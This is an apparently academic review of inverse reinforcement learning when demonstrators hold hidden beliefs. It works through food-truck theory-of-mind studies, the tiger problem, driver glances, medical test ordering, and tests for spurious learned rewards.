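The table below gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The 2017 figures are cross-validated, meaning Baker and colleagues tuned each model on some scenarios and tested it on others.

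| Model of the student | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has beliefs and updates them (full model) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Never updates his first belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Pays nothing for walking | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| No mental states, only cues from his motion | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

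The fully observed model's score of 0.72 for desires covers 73 scenarios, many of which end with the student eating at the truck he seems to want. A learner can do well on those without considering what he knew, so the overall score understates how badly the model does on the walk round the building. The model sets the student's belief to the true position of the trucks, so its near-zero score for beliefs shows that people did not assume he already knew where they were.

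The 2017 columns are probably a new analysis of the judgements behind the 2011 columns, with more of the scenarios included. Both publications describe 78 scenarios and 17 participants, 6 women and 11 men, with one man excluded.

The second experiment in 2017 used 176 new participants, who were told what the student liked and had to infer from his path where three food carts were. He preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, but the Afghani and Burmese carts could each be closed. In one scenario, he looks at the north spot, then the west spot, and returns to eat at the north one. Participants inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. This makes sense if he left the Burmese cart to look for something better and found the Afghani one closed. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to check the east.

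The full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91 (95 per cent interval 0.86 to 0.94), compared with 0.63 (0.24 to 0.83) for the fully observed model. The second interval is wide, but the two do not overlap.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The studies show that people routinely explain a detour by what the student did not know, and that a model without beliefs cannot reproduce their explanations. They cannot show that people or the full model were right about the student, who is a shape on a screen and has no favourite food.

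### Detours with other causes

A learner that allows for missing information can still misread a detour that has nothing to do with information. In the vegetarian cafe example from Evans and colleagues, the person may have taken the long route hoping for noodles, not knowing that the noodle shop was closed. But the short route passes a doughnut shop, so she may instead have known the noodle shop was closed and wanted to avoid the doughnuts.

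Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With a large enough k, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, so she changes her mind as the earlier reward gets close. A "naive" person does not foresee this, takes the route past the doughnut shop and goes in. A "sophisticated" person foresees it and takes the longer route. Their learning algorithm allows for both types, as well as for false beliefs and random error.

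They also asked people to explain the same routes. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the person had accurate information and had chosen the cafe before. Participants rated avoiding temptation highest as an explanation for her taking the long route. Another possible explanation was that she liked long walks, a spurious reward that a simpler learner might infer.

In another experiment, the noodle shop was closed and participants were not told what the walker knew. The 40 people who saw the long route wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences now came up more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the route only if the cafe's appeal and the strength of the discounting are finely balanced. Participants explained the same kind of walk differently than in the first experiment because they had been told less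 about the walker.

A third experiment tested whether such explanations affect what people think the person prefers. Participants saw her choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the 50 participants agreed. Given the reported margin of 7 percentage points, this result is consistent with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people agree with the model. But it suggests that they do not simply count her choices, which would have favoured doughnuts.

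### Restaurants and language models

All these learners need someone to list the possible beliefs and desires in advance. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, use a large language model for part of that job. It proposes hypotheses about what a person likes and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, given what the person can see. The full version of the method then uses ordinary arithmetic to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

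The main test adapts the food-truck study. A person moves between rooms, looking for one of three restaurants, and knows that restaurants are nearly always open. She can see from the first room that the Chinese restaurant is open, but she has to reach the third room to check the Japanese one. She goes to the third room, turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, her path suggests that she likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. If it was open, she walked up to it and left, so her path suggests weak or inconsistent preferences.

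Gelpí and colleagues compared their method with four ways of prompting GPT-4o to answer directly. Two of the four were ReAct, which makes the model reason in steps, and Reflexion, which makes it review its own attempts. All five methods chose among the same 20 hypotheses. One hypothesis fits the closed-restaurant case and three fit the open one, so spreading probability evenly would put 5 per cent on the right answer in the first case and 15 per cent in the second.

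| Method | Japanese closed: probability of "Japanese first, then Chinese" | Japanese open: probability of a weak or changeable preference |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with inverse planning | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Plain prompt | 1.2% | 12.6% |

In the closed case, three of the direct methods gave the right answer a lower probability than a uniform guess would have. ReAct and Reflexion instead raised the probability that she preferred Chinese food, the food she finally ate. A fully observed learner makes a similar mistake with the student: it ranks the Korean truck first and learns nothing from his trip round the building.

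The inverse-planning method's estimates changed most when the person went from the second room to the third. In a second study, Gelpí and colleagues built an exact Bayesian model in which each unseen restaurant is open with probability 0.95 and the person moves at random 1 per cent of the time. Someone who wants Japanese food then heads for the third room with a probability of about 0.94, while someone who wants Chinese food, and has seen that the Chinese restaurant is open, does so with a probability of at most 0.01. This move matters so much because it favours the Japanese hypothesis by at least 94 to 1.

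The second study used ten different paths and seven language models. With GPT-4o, the inverse-planning method's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of the exact model. The correlation was at least 0.55 for every language model, while no direct prompt produced a significant correlation. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence that separating the steps of the inference helps than of how a current model would respond to a plain prompt.

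Gelpí and colleagues suggest that their method also matches human intuition, but they collected no human judgements on the restaurant task. They reason that their method agrees with an exact model, and that a similar exact model agreed with people in the food-truck study. This is plausible because the tasks are so similar, but it remains untested.

MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching for objects in a flat, includes a human comparison. When the searcher's belief had changed during the search, GPT-4 alone identified her goal 2.7 per cent of the time. Adding inverse planning raised this to 80.4 per cent, above the human score of 65.0. When the searcher held a false belief, adding inverse planning raised the score only from 42.7 to 46.6 per cent, while people scored 76.7.

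## Checking before acting

The traveller settled the question by reading the sign once. Most checks leave some doubt. A medical test can be wrong, and a driver's view of the road goes out of date. A person then has to decide how many times to check, and she will check more when a mistake would be worse. A learner that ignores her uncertainty therefore misjudges both how bad the mistake would be and how much she minds checking.

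The standard example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) used to illustrate how an agent should act on its beliefs. A listener stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door is worth 10, and opening the tiger's door is worth −100. She can also listen, which is worth −1 and gives her an 85 per cent chance of hearing the tiger behind the correct door.

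In the original problem, the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one, and the episode continues. With two steps left, the best policy never opens a door, because the agent would then have one step left and no idea where the tiger was. The version used here avoids such deadlines by ending the episode when a door opens, with no discounting and no limit on listening.

### How long to listen

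The listener needs to remember only the lead, which is the number of reports for one side minus the number for the other. She starts with even odds, and each report multiplies the odds for the side she heard by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. For each lead, the table compares the expected future reward of opening the door that seems safe with that of listening again and then following the best rule.

| Lead | Belief that the tiger is on the leading side | Opening the other door | Listening again |
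|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 6.16 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 7.84 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.40 | 8.58 |

She should therefore listen until one side leads by three reports. She then opens the safe door 99.45 per cent of the time, so the final lead for the tiger's true side averages 3 × (0.9945 − 0.0055) = 2.97. Each listen adds an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 to that lead, so she needs 2.97/0.7 = 4.24 listens on average. Her expected return is 10 − 0.60 − 4.24 = 5.16, where 0.60 is the expected loss from sometimes opening the tiger's door and 4.24 is the expected loss from listening.

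Stopping at a lead of two would save her about one and a half listens, but she would open the tiger's door 3.0 per cent of the time and average 3.99. Waiting for a lead of four would nearly eliminate mistakes, but the extra listening would lower her average to 4.19.

### The price of listening and the missing stakes

Suppose the record includes the tiger's position, perhaps added afterwards, but not what she heard. Every step with the tiger on the left is then recorded as the same state. Of the recorded actions, 80.9 per cent are listens, 19.0 per cent open the safe door and 0.1 per cent open the tiger's door.

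The listener follows a fixed rule, but her actions look random. Her reports accumulate from one step to the next, unlike the private shocks that Rawat and Rust describe.

Listening leaves the recorded state unchanged, so it is a one-step loop. By the round-trip equation, a soft-optimal learner gives listening a reward of ln 0.809 = −0.21, but the true reward is −1. If the designer fixes the known penalty at 1, the learner has to add a spurious checking bonus of 0.79 for every listen.

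Both doors end the episode, so the learner infers that their rewards differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, which is ln(0.9945/0.0055) = 5.20. The true difference is 110. If the designer fixes the safe door's reward at 10, the learner assigns the tiger's door a reward of 4.80 instead of −100.

The learner's 5.20 equals three times ln 5.67, which is the logarithm of her odds when she stopped listening. The figure therefore reflects how sure she was when she opened the door. She demands only slightly more certainty when the tiger is worse, because each extra report multiplies her odds by 5.67. Any value for the tiger's door between about −53 and −316 leads her to stop at a lead of three, so it produces the same record and the same 5.20.

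The next table covers different levels of danger. The planner in the last two columns is a robot that has the same hearing as the listener, tracks its own belief and maximises the learned reward.

| True value of the tiger's door | Listener stops at a lead of | Learned reward for listening | Learned gap between the doors | Planner stops at a lead of | Tiger's door opened, listener / planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
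| −50 | 2 | −0.32 | 3.47 | 1 | 3.0% / 15% |
| −100 | 3 | −0.21 | 5.20 | 2 | 0.55% / 3.0% |
| −1,000 | 4 | −0.16 | 6.94 | 2 | 0.10% / 3.0% |

Making the tiger penalty ten times larger raises the learned gap by only a third. In the last row, the listener still averages 3.32, while the planner averages −23.19.

The learner does not always assign a positive reward to checking. If the reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door and only −0.1 for listening, the listener waits for a lead of four, and the learner sets the reward for listening at −0.16, slightly overestimating her dislike of it. The same thing happened in the sign example when the penalty for moving was small. The learner still greatly underestimates the stakes, inferring a gap of 6.94 between the rewards for the two doors instead of 110.

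### A reward for listening under the hard-optimal model

The record contains all three actions in the same state, so a hard-optimal learner has to assign them equal value. Without discounting, listening must have a reward of exactly 0, and the tiger's door must be worth as much as the safe one.

With a discount factor of 0.95, listening must have a positive reward. Opening the safe door now is worth 10, while listening once and opening it at the next step is worth the reward for listening plus 0.95 × 10. The two are equal only if listening earns 0.5. This figure doesn't depend on how often she listened or how dangerous the tiger is, because it requires only that both actions appear in the record.

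A planner that also discounts at 0.95 and knows where the tiger is has no reason to prefer opening the safe door to listening forever, since an endless series of listens is worth 0.5/0.05 = 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the series is worth 50 and the planner never opens a door, while with 0.9 the series is worth 5 and the planner opens the safe door immediately.

Cleaning the data would remove only part of the error. If the designer discards openings of the tiger's door as rare mistakes, the learner infers that this door is worth at most 10, which is consistent with −100 but does not favour it. The learner still infers that listening is worth 0.5.

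### Planning with the soft-optimal result

How long a planner listens depends on the gap in reward between the doors divided by the penalty for listening. The true ratio is 110, but the learned one is 5.20/0.21, or about 25, so the robot in the table stops listening at a lead of two. It meets the tiger more than five times as often as the listener did and averages a reward of 3.99 instead of 5.16.

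Choosing another temperature does not help, because it multiplies both learned numbers by the same amount and their ratio remains about 25. A temperature of 21 would give the correct gap of 110, but it would also set the penalty for listening at about 4.5.

Correcting only one of the numbers makes the robot worse. Suppose the designer knows that listening has a penalty of 1 and restores it, but keeps the learned gap of 5.20. The robot now listens once, opens the door that seems safe, and meets the tiger 15 per cent of the time, for an average return of −7.5. The spurious bonus for listening had partly offset the understated danger.

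Understating the danger also affects decisions that involve no listening. Suppose a robot that cannot listen can open a door or walk away for a reward of 0. With rewards of 10 for the safe door and 4.80 for the tiger's, opening a door at random appears to be worth 7.40, so the robot does it, although the true expected reward is −45.

If the tiger is in plain view, a planner that maximises the learned reward behaves perfectly, because listening still has a small penalty and the safe door has the highest reward. But an agent that samples from the learned policy still listens with probability 0.809 at each step, although it has nothing to find out, and it opens the tiger's door in 0.55 per cent of episodes. Its average return is 5.16, the same as the listener's, whereas opening the safe door at once would earn 10. It also matches her average number of listens, but not how that number varies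 between episodes.

### Refitting with the listener's belief

A belief-based learner needs the listener's belief at each step, which Djeumou and colleagues either take as given or construct with Bayes' rule. If the record included the listener's reports, her belief would be easy to construct, since it depends only on the lead.

According to the literature review in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Choi and Kim check whether the demonstrator's action was optimal at each belief in the data. In the tiger problem there are only seven such beliefs, one for each lead from three on the left to three on the right. If the safe door is worth 10 and listening is worth −1, the gap in value between the doors must be at least 63, because the demonstrator keeps listening at a lead of two, and at most 326, because she stops at three. The tiger's door is therefore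 worth between −316 and −53, a range that contains the true value of −100. The fully observed learner's gap, rescaled so that listening is worth −1, was 25, well below the minimum of 63.

More episodes of the same kind cannot narrow the range, because she would act the same way at every belief whichever value in the range were correct, but episodes with a different listening cost can. The 2020 paper studies this kind of problem, in which an agent decides when to stop gathering evidence, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for its decisions across several environments to be optimal. Suppose the same listener also faces the doors when each listen costs 2, and now stops at a lead of two. The gap is then at most 126, so the tiger's door is worth between −116 and −53. If she still waits for a lead of three when a listen costs 1.7, the gap must be at least 107, and the range shrinks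 to between −116 and −97.

A soft-optimal learner has no finite solution for a listener who never deviates from her rule. Suppose instead that she follows the soft-optimal model, with the true rewards and a correct belief. She opens a door 15 per cent of the time at a lead of two and 58 per cent at a lead of three. Even when she is practically certain, she listens again with probability e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The learner can infer the penalty for listening from that last figure, and then the stakes of opening a door from the frequencies at smaller leads. With the safe door fixed at 10, a learner that models her belief recovers −1 and −100 exactly from an infinitely long record.

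A fully observed learner given the same episodes estimates the reward for listening at −0.20 and the gap between the doors at 4.75, close to its earlier estimates. Allowing the listener to make soft-optimal mistakes does not correct the learner's estimates, just as it did not for the traveller.

### Drivers' glances at the road

Drivers who type or read at the wheel interrupt that task to look up and check where the car is in its lane. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) simulates such a driver on a straight, empty road. Its model uses active inference, a theory in which agents act partly to reduce their uncertainty. In the model, looking at the road has value because it provides information, and a separate preference for looking away represents the driver's wish to get on with the other task. A learner that left out the value of information could explain why the driver looks up only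 through the preference term. It would then understate her interest in the other task or infer that she enjoys looking at the road.

Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2017), in *I See What You See*, fitted a model of this kind to real driving. Seventeen people, all with safety training, drove on a public motorway at 80, 90 and 110 km/h. Cruise control managed the speed and the distance to the car in front, so the drivers only had to steer. On some stretches they also typed 30 digits shown on a head-up display, the instrument panel or the navigation screen. The experimenters told them to work as quickly and correctly as they safely could. Sensors recorded the car's movements and cameras tracked the drivers' gaze, producing four hours of data.

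The model's reward has one part for driving and one for looking. The driving part penalises distance from the centre of the lane, sideways speed, steering angle and fast steering. The looking part includes a reward for looking at the required display and a penalty for switching gaze. The model also has a noise level for the driver's sense of position and direction while she looks at each display. Her uncertainty grows while she glances away from the road, and looking back removes the increase.

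Nobody can record what a driver perceives, so Schmitt and colleagues average over what she might have perceived. They adjust the reward weights and the noise levels together to fit her steering and glances. In the tiger problem, this would mean using when the listener stops listening to infer how well she hears.

They compared five methods on how far the predicted lengths of off-road glances differed from the observed ones (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence) and on how well each method predicted the car's movements. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

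| Method | Error in glance lengths | Error in the car's movements |
|---|---|---|
| Clone the behaviour, with a guessed noise level | 0.64 | −7.00 |
| Fit the reward, with a guessed noise level | 0.55 | −8.58 |
| Fit the noise using random rewards, then the reward | 0.28 | −8.52 |
| Fit noise and reward to steering, then refit the reward | 0.27 | −8.56 |
| Fit noise and reward together | 0.25 | −8.58 |

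The first two rows use the guess that drivers sense nothing about their position or direction while looking away. With this guess, the reward-fitting method predicted shorter glances and more frequent switching than the drivers showed for two of the displays. Estimating the noise instead halved the error in glance lengths, and fitting everything together gave a further small but statistically significant gain. The four methods that fit a reward did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the car's movements.

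None of the five learners assumes that drivers sense everything. Even the cloned policy acts on an estimate of the car's position, so the study only compares different assumptions about what drivers sense imperfectly. Schmitt and colleagues also report prediction errors but not the fitted reward weights, so their results cannot show how large a spurious reward for looking at the road would be.

The fitting procedure kept every reward weight at zero or below, so looking at the road could not have earned a reward of its own anyway. A fully observed learner with the same restriction would have had to treat each look back at the road as a mistake.

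Schmitt and colleagues also could not estimate how noisily drivers perceive their position while looking at the road. The joint fit had no finite solution, because poor perception and slightly random steering produce the same record. They had to fix the perceptual noise level in advance. They could estimate it for glances at the displays, because a driver's uncertainty changes over time during those glances, while the randomness in her steering does not.

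### The ordering of medical tests

A doctor who orders tests before making a diagnosis is in the listener's position, but she can choose between several ways of listening. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, infer what such a person cares about from the tests she orders, when she stops and what she concludes. They give her a loss with three parts:

- a penalty for a wrong diagnosis, which can differ between diseases
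- a penalty for running out of time, for example because the patient develops a complication first
- the cost of each test, multiplied by a weight for how much she minds ordering it

Each test can also change the risk of running out of time, so an informative but invasive test may be a worse choice than a less informative one.

If a doctor is already certain of the disease, stopping is provably always better than ordering another test. When a dataset lists the confirmed diagnosis beside the tests that led to it, a learner that assumes full observability treats the doctor as having known the diagnosis from the start, so it must treat every test as a mistake or assign it a reward.

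Jarrett and van der Schaar avoid this by computing the doctor's belief from the test results in their data and modelling her choices as dependent on that belief. They assume Boltzmann rationality and estimate a range of plausible weights instead of a single answer.

The demonstrations use simulated doctors. In one, a doctor checks for conditions that could complicate surgery, and her penalties for the two kinds of error are 0.25 and 0.75. After 300 episodes, the most probable weights matched the true ones. Because the simulated doctor chose tests by the same rule the learner assumed, this shows that the method can recover preferences when its model is right, but not that real doctors fit the model.

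In another simulation, one hospital has a real but secret preference for one of two tests for the same disease, as it might if that test brought in more money, while other hospitals treat the two alike. The method found a lower cost weight for the favoured test at that hospital and roughly equal weights elsewhere. A learner that assumes full observability could not reliably make this distinction.

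Jarrett and van der Schaar compare their approach with IRL only in words, without running such a learner. Their example is a 2018 study of cancer screening by Petousis and others, in which the states are the possible diagnoses, the agent moves between them, and each state has a reward. They object that it is unclear what rewarding a doctor for being "in" a diagnosis would mean. This is an argument about interpretation and does not measure how wrong the inferred rewards would be.

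Their method also requires the accuracy of each test. In the tiger example, if the learner models the listener's belief but wrongly assumes she hears correctly only 75 per cent of the time, stopping at a lead of three would leave her less certain than she really is. The learner therefore infers that the danger matters less to her than it does. It estimates the reward for opening the tiger's door at between −85 and −27, which excludes the true value of −100, even though it is right about what she could observe.

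The listener may also be wrong about her own hearing. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) presents a framework that lets an investigator fix the reward and infer a demonstrator's biases instead. If the listener stops at a lead of two, she may care less about the tiger, with a gap of between 14 and 63 instead of 110. But she would also stop there with a gap of 110 if she believed that she heard correctly 90 per cent of the time.

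## How to test whether a learned reward is spurious

The easiest tests use only the data the learner already has. They check the fitted model's predictions against patterns it was not fitted to, such as how the actions follow one another and how widely the number of checks varies between episodes. A close fit to the action frequencies is not enough by itself. If the other predictions fail, an experiment that changes what the demonstrator knows can show why. When such an experiment is impossible, as with old hospital records, minimum-perturbation IRL estimates how much information would have to be missing to explain the behaviour.

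### Do actions depend on the past?

A fully observed learner assumes that nothing before the current recorded state affects the next action. You can check this by grouping all visits to one recorded state by what came before and comparing the actions across groups. The traveller's choice at the junction depends entirely on whether she has just come from the sign, but the fitted model gives each action a probability of one half either way.

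Hidden beliefs generally leave a trace of this kind. Straub and colleagues point out that, to a researcher who can't see what the agent perceives, each new state may depend on all the earlier ones, whereas states and beliefs together depend only on the previous step.

The test fails to detect hidden information that doesn't last. If pedestrians step out from behind the van independently on each pass, knowing whether the driver braked last time doesn't help predict whether she will brake now. The test works only if the record includes more than one reading while the same pedestrian is in the road. Suppose it has two readings per pass, and a pedestrian who is in the road at the first is still there at the second. The driver then brakes at both readings on 20 per cent of passes and at neither on 80 per cent. The fitted model predicts 4 per cent and 64 per cent, with braking at exactly one reading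 on the other 32 per cent.

Sorting visits by hand is impractical in larger problems. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, offer a formal test of whether the present state contains everything relevant from the past. They train one model to predict the next state from the present state and action, and another to predict the previous state and action from the present ones. If the past adds nothing, the two models' errors are unrelated. If the test detects a relationship, they add another past step to the state and repeat the test. If it still detects one after many steps, they recommend considering a model with hidden states.

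Their test would need to predict the traveller's next action to be useful here. It currently examines how states follow one another, and it assumes that actions depend only on the current state, which is the assumption in doubt. In the traveller's record, her position and her move fully determine her next position, so the test would find nothing wrong.

One past step is enough to predict what the traveller does next, because it shows whether she has just read the sign. For the listener at the tiger's doors, adding older steps always improves the prediction. She stops listening when one side leads by three reports, which can happen only after an odd number of listens, and a window of past steps containing only listens doesn't show whether the total is odd or even. In practice the improvement soon becomes hard to detect, since fewer than 6 per cent of her episodes have more than seven listens.

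### Do the counts match the fitted model?

Fitting the frequencies makes the model match the average number of sign visits, so a useful test has to compare the spread of visits across trips. The traveller visits the sign exactly once on every trip. The fitted model predicts no visits on half of her trips, one on a quarter, two on an eighth, and so on. Both means are 1, but the model's variance is 2 and the true variance is 0.

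The fitted model therefore gives her actual path a probability of ½ × 1 × ½ = ¼. A model in which she goes to the sign and then the door gives it a probability of 1. Each trip favours the second model by a factor of 4, so the factor over ten trips is 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the second model allows a 2 per cent chance of a slip at each visit to the junction, the factor over ten trips is still about 700,000.

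The listener's counts do vary, but not in the way the fitted model predicts:

| Number of listens | Share of the listener's episodes | Share under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 6.6% |
| 6 or more | 14.6% | 28.1% |

Both columns have a mean of 4.24, but the variance is 4.0 for the listener and 22.2 for the fitted model. A few dozen episodes would be enough to notice that she never opens a door before the third listen, whereas the fitted model predicts that she does so nearly half the time.

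### Why a liking can pass the same tests

A failed test shows that the recorded state leaves out something that affects her choices, but that something may not be a belief. As with the "sign already visited" flag, the record would be the same whether she needed to read the sign or only liked visiting it the first time.

Shehab and colleagues use this kind of evidence in an algorithm that learns rewards with memory. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, they call the pair of histories a negative example and infer that her reward machine was in a different node after each. Another researcher might attribute the same difference to a change in her beliefs. Shehab and colleagues treat two machines as equivalent if both lead to the same behaviour after every history, so their guarantee does not rule out a different kind of explanation that predicts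 the same behaviour.

Longer records do not solve this. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), a later version that starts from raw states, proves that histories of |S|u² steps are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. With four positions, two possible sides for the prize and two nodes, that is 32 steps. The paper also shows how to request only the most useful extensions of the recorded histories. But a traveller who needs the sign and one who likes her first visit would answer every such request identically.

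The limited memory of a reward machine does not rule out the second explanation either. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), such a machine can respond to any pattern in the history that a finite set of regular expressions can describe, but it cannot keep an unlimited count of visits. Whether the traveller has visited the sign is such a pattern. The listener's stopping rule is one too, since four nodes are enough to track whether she has listened an odd number of times and at least three times.

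An expert's mistakes can also be correlated over time. For example, a tired driver may brake too often for an hour. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* separates information that only the expert has from noise that disturbs her actions, and notes that if the noise is correlated across all time steps, nobody can tell it apart from what she intended. Separating the two then requires more assumptions or new data.

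### Changing what the demonstrator knows

The most useful new data come from situations where the payoffs are the same but the demonstrator knows something different. The demonstrator's behaviour should change if it depends on information, but not if it reflects a preference for a place or an action. The table compares a demonstrator that has the true rewards to the model fitted by the fully observed learner.

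| Change | If information explains the behaviour | If the fitted reward is right |
|---|---|---|
| She can see behind the van, and nobody is there | Never brakes beside it | Brakes on 20% of passes |
| The sign is blank | Skips it and finds the prize half the time | Visits it once per trip on average and almost always finds the prize |
| Someone announces the prize's side | Goes straight to the prize door | Visits the sign once per trip on average |
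| The listener has perfect hearing | Listens once | Listens 4.24 times on average |

The van example needs a different kind of experiment from the others, because the driver already sees pedestrians in time. Making the van see-through would mainly help the experimenter identify the passes on which the driver knows the road is clear. If the fitted reward were right, there would be only a 4 per cent chance that she would get through 14 such passes without braking. Removing the van would be a worse test because both explanations predict that she would then brake less. It would take away both the hiding place and the object she supposedly dislikes.

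When the sign is blank, the traveller's choice to visit or skip it shows whether she likes going there, and her success or failure in finding the prize shows what she knew about its location. A traveller who likes signs but doesn't know which side the prize is on would visit the blank sign and then guess, which matches neither column.

The demonstrator also has to know about the change. A traveller who does not know that the sign is blank will walk over to read it. A listener who does not know that her hearing is now perfect will wait for a lead of three, which now takes three listens. An experimenter expecting one listen might wrongly conclude that she enjoys listening. Old habits could have the same effect, so repeating the experiment until her behaviour settles can help.

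A reward that makes the prize worth less to a traveller who has not read the sign can't explain why she skips the sign when she hears which side the prize is on. A defender could revise the reward so that the prize is worth less to anyone who doesn't know where it is, but the reward would then depend on her belief, so the learner would have to model her belief after all.

Varying the quality of the information is a stronger test than removing it. If the listener's hearing were no better than chance, she would not listen at all. If she heard correctly 60 per cent of the time, she should wait for a lead of four, which takes 13.4 listens on average. The average falls to 4.24 at 85 per cent and 1 at 100 per cent. A liking for listening would not easily explain this rise and fall, because it predicts an average of 4.24 at every level of accuracy.

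In a similar task, Lu, Yi and Zhang (2019), in *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, asked 104 adults to work out which of two jars an experimenter had chosen. They could draw up to 20 beads from it, putting each one back, and a correct answer earned 10 points minus a deduction for the beads drawn. In one condition 60 per cent of the beads in a jar were one colour, and in another 80 per cent were. The reward for a correct answer and the deduction per bead were the same in both, but participants drew fewer beads in the 80 per cent condition, where each bead was more informative, and a liking for drawing beads would not explain that difference.

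They played close to the best strategy, earning 94 per cent of the maximum expected gain on average, but they drew too few beads when beads were free or cost 0.1 points and too many when beads cost 0.4. A learner that modelled their beliefs but assumed perfect planning could infer that they disliked drawing beads at one price and liked it at another. The direction in which behaviour changes is safer evidence than the exact number of draws.

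*Heat stress impacts affective processes and risk-taking behaviour* notes that people usually draw more beads at a 60:40 ratio than at ratios where each bead is more informative, but that some studies found no significant difference between 60:40 and 80:20. A null result in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that someone likes checking for its own sake.

### When people like knowing

Some people want information they cannot use. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, offered participants a lottery with an even chance of winning 20 cents. While they waited for the result, they could watch one of two sets of cards. Only one set revealed whether they had won, and neither could affect the outcome. Watching the informative set took 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents off any winnings.

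In the first experiment, 40 people chose the informative cards on 44 per cent of trials and gave up 2.9 per cent of the available winnings to do so. They chose these cards well over half the time when the cards were free, and some still chose them when they cost 5 cents. A model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty described the choices of 37 of the 40 people better than a model in which people value information only for its use. People also accepted pain for early information. In *When knowledge hurts*, they accepted even high levels of pain on nearly half of the trials to learn the result of a coin flip early.

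A traveller who likes knowing the answer for its own sake would skip a blank sign, and would have no reason to read a working one after someone had announced the answer. A traveller who reads the sign only to choose a door would behave the same way, so neither experiment can distinguish them. To tell them apart, the experimenter could assign the traveller a door by tossing a coin and leave the sign working, so that reading it can't improve her result. If she still goes to the sign, but skips it when it is blank, she likes knowing the answer and does not care about the place.

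Such a preference would be real, so a learner should keep it. But a fixed value on the sign's cell would still misrepresent it, because it would also reward visits to a blank sign.

### How much information would have to be missing?

Benac and colleagues designed minimum-perturbation IRL for records such as a doctor's past decisions, where nobody can change what the doctor knew at the time. The method finds the smallest change to the learner's information that would make the recorded actions look close to optimal.

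The method gives each episode n a set of numbers, z_n, that represents everything the expert saw but the record omits. It looks for the smallest z_n that brings the mismatch between the recorded actions and the best policy below a chosen limit. If every z_n is zero, this is ordinary IRL. The method has to penalise the size of z_n because otherwise z_n could encode every action in the episode.

The size also needs a fixed meaning. If the reward contained a term such as 5z, the learner could replace it with 50z and make every z ten times smaller without changing anything else. Benac and colleagues prevent this by adding z directly to the reward:

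r(z_n, x, a) = r̄(x,a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_{n,k,a}

Here r̄ is a reward shared by all episodes, and each μ_k is a point in the space of recorded states. The function κ is 1 at μ_k and fades to 0 further away. Each entry of z_n therefore raises or lowers the reward for one action near one point, and the size of z_n is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The fitting has two phases:

1. Hold every z_n at zero and fit the shared reward with ordinary soft-optimal IRL.
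2. Freeze the shared reward and fit the z_n for each episode, with penalties that keep most of its numbers at or near zero.

An extra penalty in the second phase keeps the model's behaviour at z = 0 close to the result of the first phase, so the perturbations can explain only the behaviour that the recorded states left unexplained.

Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation, a cancer-treatment simulator and real intensive-care data. In the navigation tasks, the learner sees only the agent's position. The agent heads for a central square and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden fact. Two harder versions add a second turn, which depends on either the same fact or a different one. The accuracy figures below show how often the model's choice matched the expert's. For the navigation tasks, they count only the regions where the choice depends on a hidden fact.

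| Task and record | Ordinary IRL | With perturbations | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn, one hidden bit | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden bit | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden bits | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two tissue measures and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
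| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The size of z depends on the amount of hidden information, not the number of turns. The perturbations fall into two groups when there is one hidden bit and four when there are two. They also show where the record is inadequate. For example, in the cancer simulator with time as the only feature, ordinary IRL predicts badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations appear near those months.

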